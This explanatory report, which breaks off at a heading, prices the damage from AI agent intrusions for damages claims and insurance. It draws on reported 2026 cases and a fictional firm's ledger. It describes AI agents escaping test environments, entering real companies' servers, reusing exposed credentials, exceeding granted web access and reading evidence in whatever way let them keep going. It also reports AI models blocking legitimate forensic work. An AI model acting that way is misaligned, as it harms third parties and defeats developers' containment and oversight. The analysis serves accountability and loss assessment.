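# Pricing the harm from AI agent intrusions for damages and insurance

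## What an agent intrusion is and why it has more than one price

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. (An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, open web pages and log in to services, sometimes for many hours with nobody watching.) OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running the agents in a test of how well its models could attack software, and nobody there had told them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in lasted from 10 to 12 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own agents. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the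 California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit in November, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

An agent intrusion is unauthorised access to a third party's systems by an AI agent acting without a human instruction to break into them. In most of the known cases, a tester had told the agent to break into a made-up company inside a sealed exercise, but nobody had told it to attack a real one.

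The victim is the organisation whose systems the agent enters. The developer is the company that builds, trains or tests the model behind the agent, and the deployer is a company that puts an agent to work in its own business or product. Containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep an agent inside the systems it is allowed to use. The definition covers only harm to a third party, so it excludes damage OpenAI did to itself when its agents also got into its own cloud and read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a summary of the company's technical report.

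### The known cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to check their records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a September follow-up it added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed, so the figure of three that still circulates is out of date. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had entered a real website during a test conducted by Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. The next day Meta, the owner of Facebook, confirmed a case of its own in a statement that Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity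 Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

| Date | Developer | Who was on the receiving end | Reported damage | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Unnamed third party | Administrator access, theft of further credentials, changed settings, exposure of one person's personal information | Anthropic |
| April 2026 or later | Anthropic | Company with nearly the same name as a fictional test target | Download of all user email addresses, copying of chat histories, deletion of a user account | Anthropic |
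| April 2026 or later | Anthropic | Security company, plus 14 other systems that ran a malicious software package | Theft of the security company's credentials, access to its database | Anthropic |
| April 2026 or later | Anthropic | One company's web application | Access to the application, until the agent stopped of its own accord | Anthropic |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | A customer's workload hosted at Modal Labs, a cloud company | Control of the workload, which the agent kept as a base for later attacks | OpenAI |
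| 10–12 July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Agents' code running on 41 production servers, loss of credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | OpenAI (dates), Axios (damage) |
| Reported 29 July 2026 | OpenAI | Website sharing a fictional target's name | Use of found credentials to operate the site, no known impact beyond the site's own data | OpenAI |
| Disclosed 5 August 2026 | Meta | Unnamed company | Changes to internal systems | Mann |
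| Alleged 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | Mostly unidentified | Loss of control over agents "over 80 times" in testing | California Attorney General |

The bottom row differs in kind from the others. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, but these weren't necessarily all break-ins, because an agent can escape a test without affecting anyone. The Attorney General names some other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information, but the total number of victims is unknown.

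In the Modal Labs case, the loss to be priced belongs to Modal's customer. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Axios that the customer had left its own code open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's platform was never compromised (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*). Modal may have had some checking to do as well.

Two rows may also describe the same victim. In an Anthropic case and in the OpenAI website case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, or nearly the same, and both tests came from Irregular. Inside the company it entered, Anthropic's agent found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. Those accounts may have come from Anthropic's own four runs against that target, and neither developer names the company, so it is a guess that the victim is the same. If the guess is right, one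 small firm could seek damages from two developers, and someone would have to work out which developer caused which damage.

The list is almost certainly too short. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed anything. Those break-ins are on record only because Anthropic went looking. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, cautions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that companies may have failed to report, or failed to catch, much more severe incidents than the ones it lists. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne said, "We don't really know the scale of the problem."

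The developers' disclosures also contain no sums of money. They list servers, credentials and user records, and someone else has to put a dollar value on those.

### Escapes, misused access and criminals

Every break-in in the table began in a test. The agent was supposed to stay in a closed environment but reached the open internet, either because it found its own way out, as at OpenAI in July, or because someone had left the environment connected by mistake, as with Irregular. Anthropic at first stressed this difference and described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it partly retracted that, having concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The victim's repair bill is the same in either case, but the difference matters when a court considers who was at fault.

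An agent can also do harm with access that its deployer deliberately gave it. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI reports 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the agent reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that had permission to use the web. They collected digital keys that other people had left exposed and used them to pull figures from an FBI crime statistics site.

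These last cases are near the edge of the definition. Using somebody else's key is unauthorised access, even if the statistics behind it were public and the loss was close to nothing. Posting messages on a wiki that anyone may edit is not, and the same agents did this some 30 times on a chemistry teacher's site. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares such postings to spam. OpenAI made roughly the same distinction. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, it handled Hugging Face as a security incident and the posts on a German wiki as misaligned behaviour by a model. The teacher still has 30 edits to clean up, but the cost of doing so is small.

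Finally, a criminal can direct an agent to break into someone's systems. This is ordinary computer crime with a new tool. The culprit has a motive, and the victim's first problem is finding them. The figures that follow mainly concern agents that escape from tests or misuse access they were granted. In those cases, the victim can seek compensation only from a developer or deployer who never wanted the break-in.

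### Four figures for one break-in

The cost of an intrusion depends on who is asking. To show how much the answers can differ, this section uses a fictional software company, the example firm, with $100 million in yearly revenue and records on 200,000 people. An agent gets into the firm's systems. The amounts below are made up to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

The firm spends $600,000 to investigate and stop the intrusion and repair the damage, which is its response cost. It loses $300,000 in profit while its product is offline. It also spends $100,000 on new monitoring software. The total is $1 million, but **the victim's loss** is $900,000 because the software is betterment, and a victim normally cannot recover spending that leaves its systems better than they were before the intrusion.

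**The loss to society** differs from the firm's $900,000 loss. Suppose rival companies gained $200,000 of the profit the firm lost. Society as a whole didn't lose that money, so we subtract it. Suppose also that the firm's customers spent $400,000 changing passwords and checking their own systems. That spending doesn't appear in the firm's books, so we add it. The loss to society is then $900,000 − $200,000 + $400,000 = $1.1 million. This total still omits costs to people the agent never touched. California argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves against AI companies' experiments. That cost is real but hard to attribute to any single break-in.

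Another price is **the damages a court would award**. Compensatory damages are meant to put the victim where it would have been without the wrong, which suggests $900,000. But the firm has to prove each item, and the law has to allow recovery of that kind of loss from that defendant. If the judge accepts the response cost but rejects the lost profit, the award is $600,000. A court may sometimes add punitive damages to punish and deter. The victim can collect only what the defendant can pay. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the full harm it causes, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

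**The sum an insurer pays** depends on the policy. Each policy has a trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer pays (such as unauthorised access), and a limit, the most the insurer will pay. First-party cover is for the policyholder's own losses, and third-party cover is for claims that others bring against the policyholder. Suppose the firm's first-party policy covers response costs above the first $100,000, up to a limit of $2 million, and excludes profit lost in short outages. The insurer pays $500,000. It can then try to recover that money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation.

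The same break-in has therefore cost $900,000, $1.1 million, $600,000 or $500,000, depending on whose costs are counted. All four figures are correct, but adding them up would count some costs twice, because the $500,000 the insurer pays is part of the same response cost. The gap that matters most for safety is between what society loses and what the developer pays. A developer that expects to pay $600,000 for $1.1 million of harm has too little reason to spend on containment.

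### Expected loss and the heavy tail

All four of those figures look back at an intrusion that has already happened. An insurer setting a premium, or a developer deciding how much containment to buy, needs a fifth figure, worked out beforehand, and that is the **expected loss**: the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, added up. Here is a made-up year for the example firm, in which it has a 90% chance of no intrusion at all:

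| Chance in the year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $100,000 | $9,000 |
| 0.9% | $2 million | $18,000 |
| 0.1% | $60 million | $60,000 |

The expected loss is $87,000 a year. More than two thirds of it comes from an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance. When a few very large losses make up much of the total like this, the pattern is called a heavy tail.

When losses are heavy-tailed, the average from a short record is often too low. In this example, nine intrusions out of ten cost $100,000 and one in a hundred costs $60 million. Suppose an analyst has records of eight past intrusions, the number in the table of known cases if one leaves out California's allegation. The chance that none of the eight is a $60 million intrusion is 0.99 to the eighth power, or about 92%. Without a $60 million case, the average intrusion costs about $270,000, while the true average is $870,000.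 Even a careful analyst will therefore most likely set the price at about a third of what it should be.

The real record is weaker than that, because the calculation treats the eight cases as independent. Six of them (all four of Anthropic's, Meta's, and OpenAI's website) go back to tests that Irregular built. When many policyholders suffer losses from one shared cause, insurers call it accumulation. The malicious package in the Anthropic case, which was online for about an hour and was run by 15 systems, was a small example.

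The probability of an intrusion is no easier to estimate than the size of the harm. Anthropic's first search found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, about one in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and ended with seven such runs, about one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, almost all of it due to the choice of what to count as an opportunity for a break-in. Neither rate gives the probability that an agent will break into a particular company's systems.

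Some of the cheap cases were also near misses, incidents that did little damage but could have done much more. The Anthropic agent that stopped on its own looks like one. When Anthropic replayed that run from earlier points, the model kept attacking the target most of the time. The victim's actual loss may have been small, but the expected loss when the agent got in was larger. A price based only on what victims have already paid would leave out the difference.

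## Listing and costing the victim's losses

Of the various prices for an intrusion, the victim's own loss comes first, because a court or an insurer has to start from it. The way to work it out is a ledger: a list of everything the victim had to spend or give up because of the intrusion, with an amount and a reason beside each entry. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix what would have happened without the intrusion.
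2. Inventory everything the agent touched.
3. Put a cost on each item.
4. Remove betterment and double counting.
5. State a range, along with the assumptions behind it.

### What would have happened anyway

The victim's loss is the difference between the year it had and the year it would have had without the intrusion. To show what would have happened, the victim needs budgets and sales forecasts made before the intrusion, because a forecast written afterwards by someone seeking damages is weak evidence.

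Some of the spending that follows a break-in would have happened anyway. Suppose a firm had planned a $100,000 security review for October but orders it in July because of an intrusion. The intrusion has cost the firm three months' use of the money, which at 8% yearly interest is $2,000, not the full $100,000. The same reasoning applies to replacing servers near the end of their lives and to outside responders who already receive a yearly retainer.

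A careless comparison can hide a loss as well as inflate one. On 3 September, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion. Nobody knows what Nvidia would have offered if the break-in had not happened. If it would have offered 1% more, the break-in reduced the company's value by about $129 million. Without some way to estimate that higher price, a ledger should leave the loss in company value blank rather than enter zero. Reputation loss is difficult to price for the same reason, and researchers have tried to measure it in breach cost studies.

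### Hugging Face's repair inventory

The next step is to list everything the agent touched or might have touched. Hugging Face has published more about its repairs than any other victim, so its case is the best basis for the list.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. By then the company had rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It had also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and a check of its published software packages found them clean.

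A longer technical timeline followed on 27 July. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agent between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. OpenAI dates the break-in to 10 to 12 July, so the longer period probably includes the agent's activity on the outside machine it used as a base. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets, which seem to have held material from the hacking test it was taking. It also read technical records of search queries.

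Hugging Face rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure from clean images, which are stored copies of a server's software known to be sound, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. That piece reprints an article in The Register about a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The article mentions three partial datasets, while Hugging Face counts five. Five is the better number for an inventory because it comes from the company's own reconstruction, and an undercount could leave a dataset's owner uninformed.

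| Entry | Work it caused | Treatment in a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 agent actions | Reconstruction by staff, software and outside specialists | Count |
| About a third of infrastructure | Rebuilding from clean images | Count, minus any replacement already due |
| Affected credentials | Cancelling and replacing them | Count |
| Other credentials | Replacing them as a precaution | Count if the precaution was reasonable at the time |
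| Five datasets and some search records | Working out whose they were and telling the owners | Count the work, value the contents separately |
| Public models and software packages | Checks that found no tampering | Count the checks |
| New access controls and faster alerts | Design and installation | Leave out as betterment |
| Users' access tokens | Replacement by users, on Hugging Face's advice | Leave out of the company's loss, add to society's |

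Somebody had to confirm that nothing was wrong with the public models, on a site with more than 3 million models by Huang's count. The row for public models is easy to forget because they were undamaged, but such a check can cost a victim a good deal of money even when it finds no loss.

No dollar total for all this work appears to be public, so the inventory lists quantities without prices. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor the news reports describing the rebuild included one. The company also didn't report how long any part of its service was down, though it apologised for any disruption.

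The list of losses includes almost no destroyed property. The agent only simulated the cloud commands that could have deleted or damaged something, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The company lost mostly its staff's time, plus whatever it paid outsiders.

### What agents add to the bill

An agent can take thousands of actions over a weekend, and the victim then has to review them. Forlini reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but the rest included the route that worked. At five minutes per action, one person would need about 1,470 hours to read the whole record, which would cost $220,000 at $150 an hour. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face called reconstruction by hand impractical. It used AI tools to decode the material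 and rebuild the timeline, which it said took hours instead of the usual days.

The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of harm. If software reviews the failed attempts, ten times as many might add very little to the victim's costs, while a single successful attempt can force the victim to rebuild a whole group of servers. A developer shouldn't owe less because its agent needed few actions.

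The AI tools used in the investigation also cost money. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models, but their safety rules blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish investigation from attack. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. Most victims have no such hardware and would have to rent some or pay specialists to read the logs. Either expense should be counted among the victim's losses.

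Agents also leave a confusing mess. At Hugging Face, they scattered code from their hacking exercise across the company's systems, and the defenders struggled to tell it apart from a rootkit, a hidden program that gives an intruder lasting control. According to Red Sky Alliance, the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about. But the sloppiness helped the defenders in one way, because the agents often left behind the keys to files they had encrypted.

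Rebuilding a system that may be clean is often worth the cost. Suppose an analyst would need 20 hours to clear a doubtful server, at a cost of $3,000, while a rebuild from a clean image would take 6 hours and cost $900. The rebuild is cheaper even if the server was clean all along. For a system that is expensive to rebuild, such as a database with years of changes in it, the choice depends on the risk. If there is a 5% chance that the agent left behind something that could do $1 million of damage, the victim can justify spending up to $50,000 to remove the doubt.

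Much of that doubt exists because the developer has the better records. Ticong (2026) points out in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that the victim sees only what happened on its own systems, while the agent's operator holds the fuller log. A victim may have to replace credentials or rebuild systems before it receives that log. Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve some of the agent's logs from the outside machine while stopping the intrusion, but 17,600 is only the number of actions it could recover.

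The timing suggests that Hugging Face spent some of its money only because it didn't know what the agents had done. It had already rebuilt the compromised servers by 16 July, and Red Sky Alliance reports that its talks with OpenAI began on or around 20 July. If OpenAI had noticed its agents on the first day and handed over their logs, Hugging Face might have been able to clear some systems instead of rebuilding them, though nobody outside the two companies can say how many. Sending logs promptly is probably the cheapest way for a developer to reduce the harm after a break-in. Free help of this kind lowers the victim's loss, and the ledger should show the lower figure.

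Late or missing logs also make it harder for the victim to recover its losses, because the company that may have to pay holds the evidence of how much it owes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability and legal discovery (how each side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other) among the unresolved questions.

### Costs that the two sides will dispute

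When a salaried engineer spends July cleaning up after an agent instead of building a product, the firm loses the product work, even though its payroll doesn't change. A developer could argue that an unchanged payroll means no loss, so staff time is much easier to dispute than an outside specialist's invoice. The firm pays its engineers because it expects their time to be worth at least what they cost, so the cost of an hour is a fairly cautious estimate of what the firm gave up.

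Staff time is a real loss in most cases, but the victim should be able to name the work that was delayed. If the firm employs a team to respond to break-ins and the team would otherwise have had little to do that month, its hours displaced little other work. The hourly rate can also overstate the loss. A rate of $150 usually includes benefits, equipment and a share of office rent, and the rent would have been the same without the intrusion. Timesheets from the first day help a great deal. Ticong advises affected companies to record labour and outside expenses from the start and to log service disruption separately. Whether a court will accept the hours depends partly on what the relevant statute means by "loss".

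A developer could also object that precautionary rebuilding was a panicked reaction. By Axios' account, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The published figures don't include how many servers make up a third of the infrastructure, but if the number is much larger than 41, a developer could argue that it should pay for only 41. The decision should be judged by what the defenders could have known when they made it. In the second week of July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was dealing with, what it was trying to do or whether the strange code on its systems was harmless. A precaution may have been the only sensible choice at the time, even if it looks excessive after everyone has read the logs.

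There has to be some limit on which replacement costs count, though. If an agent reached one web server, the victim shouldn't recover the cost of replacing every laptop in the company. A short note written at the time, explaining why a system was in doubt and what it would have cost to confirm it was clean, would settle many of these disputes.

Some sales missed during an outage are only delayed, since a customer who can't buy on Tuesday may buy on Friday. A delayed sale costs the victim only a little interest, so the main loss is the sales that never happen. To find out how many sales returned, the victim can compare its revenue in the weeks after the outage with its earlier forecast. The example firm, with $100 million in yearly revenue, takes in about $274,000 a day. If it loses a quarter of its sales for four days, it is short by about $274,000. If its revenue then runs 5% above forecast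 for ten days, it recovers about $137,000, which leaves a shortfall of about $137,000.

Lost revenue also overstates the loss, because a firm that sells less spends less on payment fees, computing and support. The loss is the lost revenue minus any avoided costs. For software firms, this is a large share of the lost revenue, since most of their costs, especially salaries, continue through an outage.

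Subscriptions make lost revenue harder to estimate. A customer who has already paid for the year doesn't stop paying because the product was slow for four days. The seller may instead lose money through refunds, or months later when some customers don't renew. A loss estimate based on daily revenue will then be too high for the week of the outage and may leave out the later cancellations.

### Betterment and double counting

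Hugging Face's list of measures includes both repair and betterment. Rebuilding a compromised server is repair, because it puts the server back as it was. Stricter access controls, and alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, leave the company better protected than before, so they are betterment, even if the company would never have thought of them without the break-in.

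Closing the weakness that let the agent in is harder to classify. The fix improves the system, which suggests betterment, but it is also part of recovery, because no responsible firm would put the system back online with the flaw still in it. One workable rule is to count the emergency fix that lets the service return and leave out any redesign that follows. A single invoice can also cover both response work and improvements. Hugging Face engaged its forensic specialists both to investigate the incident and to review its security policies and procedures. The investigation is a response cost, but the policy review mostly isn't, so the bill needs to be split.

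The victim's damages probably shouldn't be reduced by the value of learning about the flaw. A developer might argue for this deduction on the grounds that its agent gave the victim a free security test, and the argument has some economic merit because the victim now has a safer system. But the deduction would make the victim pay for a test it didn't order, when firms can buy such tests at a time of their choosing from testers who don't steal their credentials.

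Firms usually double count losses by accident. For example, a firm may list both the hours its engineers spent on the clean-up and the profit it lost because a new feature was late. If the feature was late because the engineers were on the clean-up, this counts the same loss twice. Refunds to customers can also overlap with lost revenue for the same days. A fall in the company's value can overlap with the repair bill, since a buyer who knows about the bill will already have taken it off the price.

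The risk of double counting grows when two developers' agents have entered the same company, as may have happened to the small firm whose name matched a fictional test target. If one investigation covered both break-ins, the firm can split the forensics bill between the two developers, but it can't claim the full amount from each.

### The $100 million request

The largest figure attached to the Hugging Face break-in is $100 million. In late July, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full record of what its agents had done and to commit that much in computing power, so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* calls the request an invoice. If it were one, it would price a single agent intrusion at $100 million.

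The inventoried losses fall far short of $100 million. According to Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Delangue told CNN that the company has about 200 people. Even if all of them had worked 24 hours a day from 13 July, when the recorded activity ended, through 16 July, when the company announced that it had rebuilt the compromised servers, their 19,200 hours would have cost $2.9 million at $150 an hour. Forensic fees, lawyers, computing and later work would add to this, but for labour alone to reach $100 million, all 200 people would have to work full-time on the cleanup for 20 months. Lost business could account for some of the difference, although Hugging Face has not reported any.

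The terms of Delangue's request don't fit compensation either. Compensation goes to whoever suffered the loss, but Delangue asked for resources for a community. The community would use them to build things that did not exist before the break-in, which would count as betterment in a ledger. Computing power is also an awkward way to pay a debt, because Hugging Face can't pay its forensic specialists with it and $100 million of computing at list price presumably costs OpenAI less than that to supply.

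TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) interprets the request as a call for shared resources, leaving aside liability and penalties. That seems right, and there is a decent argument for such a contribution. A list of the victim's losses leaves out what other companies spend on protecting themselves, and a fund for common defences would repay a little of that. But the amount should then depend on what those companies spent. Delangue offered no such calculation, and argued only that an unprecedented event called for an unprecedented response.

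Novak sees some pressure in the request and thinks Hugging Face, a small company that can't easily fight OpenAI in court, may be hinting that a donation would make the problem go away. Delangue said that Hugging Face did not want to sue and lacked the legal resources to do so, and he described its talks with OpenAI as "good conversations". If a payment did prevent a lawsuit, it would partly compensate Hugging Face, but its size would mostly reflect how badly each side wanted to avoid court.

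OpenAI had agreed to neither part of the request when The Next Web reported on it. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September the company offered $1 billion in AI credits to cyber defenders. That is ten times the amount Delangue wanted, but an offer to defenders in general does not reimburse Hugging Face for its repairs, whatever prompted it. Anyone pricing agent intrusions should leave both numbers out of the data.

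The agents' records, the unpriced half of Delangue's public request, had more to do with Hugging Face's actual loss. If Hugging Face had received them early enough, it could have rebuilt less. By the time Delangue asked, they were useful mainly to researchers and to anyone checking the bill.

### A ledger for the example firm

There is no published total from a real victim, so the amounts below are illustrative figures for the example firm. They replace the rounder amounts in the comparison of four prices, and every later calculation uses them.

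An AI agent gets into a firm's systems. Clean-up takes 4,000 hours of staff time, roughly four weeks' work for 25 people, and a quarter of the firm's service is down for four days. The firm keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after costs that vary with sales.

| Item | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 4,000 hours × $150 | $600,000 |
| Outside forensics | Invoices | $500,000 |
| Rebuilding | Contractors and extra computing | $300,000 |
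| Legal work and notices | Invoices | $200,000 |
| Lost profit | $100 million ÷ 365 × 4 days × 25% × 60% | about $164,000 |
| **Victim's loss** | | **about $1.76 million** |
| Hardening | Left out as betterment | $400,000 |

The rebuilding line covers only contractors and extra computing, because the staff time line already includes the hours of the firm's own engineers. The total excludes the hardening, which is new protection the firm chose to buy after the intrusion. If the firm included the hardening, it would report $2.16 million and overstate its loss by nearly a quarter.

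Response costs are $1.6 million, or about nine tenths of the total. This is expected if the Hugging Face case is typical, since it involved a lot of investigation and rebuilding but very little destruction. The split would be different for a break-in that stopped the whole business.

The estimate depends on assumptions about staff time and lost profit. If only 1,000 of the 4,000 staff hours were overtime or temporary cover, an insurer or a court might count only those, because the firm would have paid the other salaries anyway. The lost profit on sales could range from nothing, if every customer bought a little later, to about $658,000, if the whole service was down for the four days and no sales came back.

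| Staff time counted | All sales merely delayed | A quarter of sales lost | All sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 hours | $1.60 million | $1.76 million | $2.26 million |
| 1,000 hours | $1.15 million | $1.31 million | $1.81 million |

The highest total is almost twice the lowest, although the agent did the same things on the firm's systems in all six cases. The rule about salaries changes the total by $450,000, nearly three times the lost profit in the main estimate. The firm should therefore make sure its timesheets are complete and accurate before it spends much effort on a sales forecast.

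The firm should report a loss of about $1.76 million, with a range from $1.15 million to $2.26 million, and attach its assumptions so that readers can change any they disagree with. The range is narrower than the real uncertainty because it keeps the $300,000 of rebuilding fixed, though a sceptical insurer might call part of that excessive. It also includes nothing for any copied code and, apart from the cost of sending out notices, nothing for the exposed records of 200,000 people.

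## Checking the figure against breach cost studies

The example firm's ledger came to about $1.76 million. One way to check that figure is to compare it with the average cost of other break-ins, which several organisations publish every year. Those averages range from about $116,000 to about $5 million, mainly because the researchers study different companies and count different costs. It helps to know how each average was calculated before using it.

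### How the studies get their numbers

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives the best-known average cost of a breach, $4.99 million worldwide. That is up 12% in a year and the highest on record. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the fieldwork. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), this edition draws on 3,558 interviews about breaches at 602 organisations.

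IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) relies on estimates rather than invoices. The people Ponemon interviews place each type of cost on a number line, then separately estimate indirect costs and lost opportunities. The costs fall under four activities: detecting the breach, notifying people, dealing with the aftermath (help desks, credit monitoring, lawyers, fines) and losing business. Ponemon extrapolates the value of customers who left or never signed up.

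IBM acknowledges that its sample isn't random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and that each year's organisations are different. Some of the 12% rise may reflect who took part. The American average, which the law firm Baker Donelson gives as $11.5 million in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), is probably less reliable. About 66 of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition were American, and if the 2026 sample was similar, a few very expensive breaches could change that average a lot. Emerging Europe adds that IBM sells the kinds of security products its findings favour.

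Insurance claims are a firmer record because insurers usually want to see a bill before they pay. NetDiligence, a company that helps insurers and their customers respond to break-ins, collects claims from insurers every year. Its *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from incidents between 2020 and 2024. For each claim, the insurer reports what it paid and estimates the incident's total cost, including the policyholder's share. After dropping claims with no reported cost or one below $1,000, NetDiligence found an average cost of $264,000 for companies with less than $2 billion in yearly revenue and $10.3 million for larger ones. NetDiligence (2026) released a sixteenth edition in September, and its averages are the better ones to use for pricing a real claim.

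Other claims data give similar or lower figures for ordinary incidents. The insurer Coalition, which has more than 100,000 policyholders, reported an average claim of $116,000 for 2025 (Risk & Insurance, *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*, 2026). Verizon's 2026 Breach Impact Study has the largest set, with 69,683 claims. Half of its claims from large enterprises exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million (Hinton, *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, 2026).

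Researchers can also work from public records, as Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND did in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016). Most large-sample work since has started from this paper. Romanosky used a commercial database of more than 12,000 incidents, compiled from sources such as news reports and court filings, though only a small fraction of the entries included a cost. The typical incident cost less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of the company's yearly revenue.

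The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, uses a later version of the same database for its Information Risk Insights Study. In the 2025 edition, the median loss had grown about fifteenfold since 2008, from $190,000 to almost $3 million. Incidents have probably become more expensive, but a fifteenfold rise seems too large to reflect that alone. If small incidents now attract less news coverage than in 2008, the median of the reported incidents would rise even if nothing else changed.

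### Why the averages disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice between a mean and a median. The mean is the total cost divided by the number of incidents, and the median is the cost of the middle incident when they are ranked by cost. For data breaches, Romanosky found a mean of almost $6 million and a median of $170,000 in the same data. Losses are heavy-tailed, so a few very large ones can pull the mean far above what a typical victim loses.

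A few large claims strongly affect NetDiligence's totals and averages. Eight claims exceeded $100 million each. They make up at least a sixth of the $4.8 billion total, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the claims with a usable cost. For smaller companies, the yearly average jumped to $436,000 in 2022, largely because of two incidents, and fell back to $205,000 a year later.

Company size matters nearly as much. These are NetDiligence's averages by yearly revenue:

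| Yearly revenue | Claims | Average cost | Largest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 million | 4,009 | $142,000 | $10.4 million |
| $50 million to $300 million | 1,775 | $374,000 | $25 million |
| $300 million to $2 billion | 508 | $2.0 million | $108 million |
| $2 billion to $10 billion | 187 | $5.1 million | $268 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 43 | $30.5 million | $503.5 million |

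The example firm belongs in the second row. IBM's worldwide average of $4.99 million is close to the figure in the fourth row, which covers companies at least twenty times as big. That is a good reason not to apply the average to a small company, though it doesn't prove that IBM's sample consists of such large ones. The trend also differs by size. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the insurer Chubb's average American claim from businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in 2025, to about $4.4 million, while claims from small and medium businesses held steady.

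Each source also leaves out different incidents. Claims data cover only companies that had insurance and used it, and public databases cover only incidents that became public. IBM restricted its 2025 edition to breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records, which excluded any break-in that exposed no records, even if it required extensive rebuilding. None of these sources can include victims that never noticed the break-in, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents entered hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Unnoticed break-ins presumably have small repair bills, so leaving them out makes the average look too high.

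The sources also count different costs. Ponemon includes in-house investigation and an extrapolated value for lost customers, while insurers mostly see outside bills, lost income and legal costs. Insurers pay only part of the costs they see. In NetDiligence's data, they paid 69% of the total cost at companies with less than $2 billion in revenue and 27% at larger ones.

Two other firms disagree about how much of the loss ends up in claims. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the broker Willis studied 5,500 claims and concluded that insurance adequately covers more than 95% of average data breach losses. Hinton reports that Cyberwrite, which sells estimates of cyber losses, compared 26 documented incidents with Verizon's claims benchmarks. It found losses of up to 140 times the top benchmark and concluded that many organisations are underinsured. Both firms have a commercial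 interest in the question, but they could both be right, because Willis was describing average losses and Cyberwrite picked major attacks. Claims are a decent guide to losses from ordinary incidents, but not from catastrophes, where losses continue well past the policy's limit.

### Cost per record

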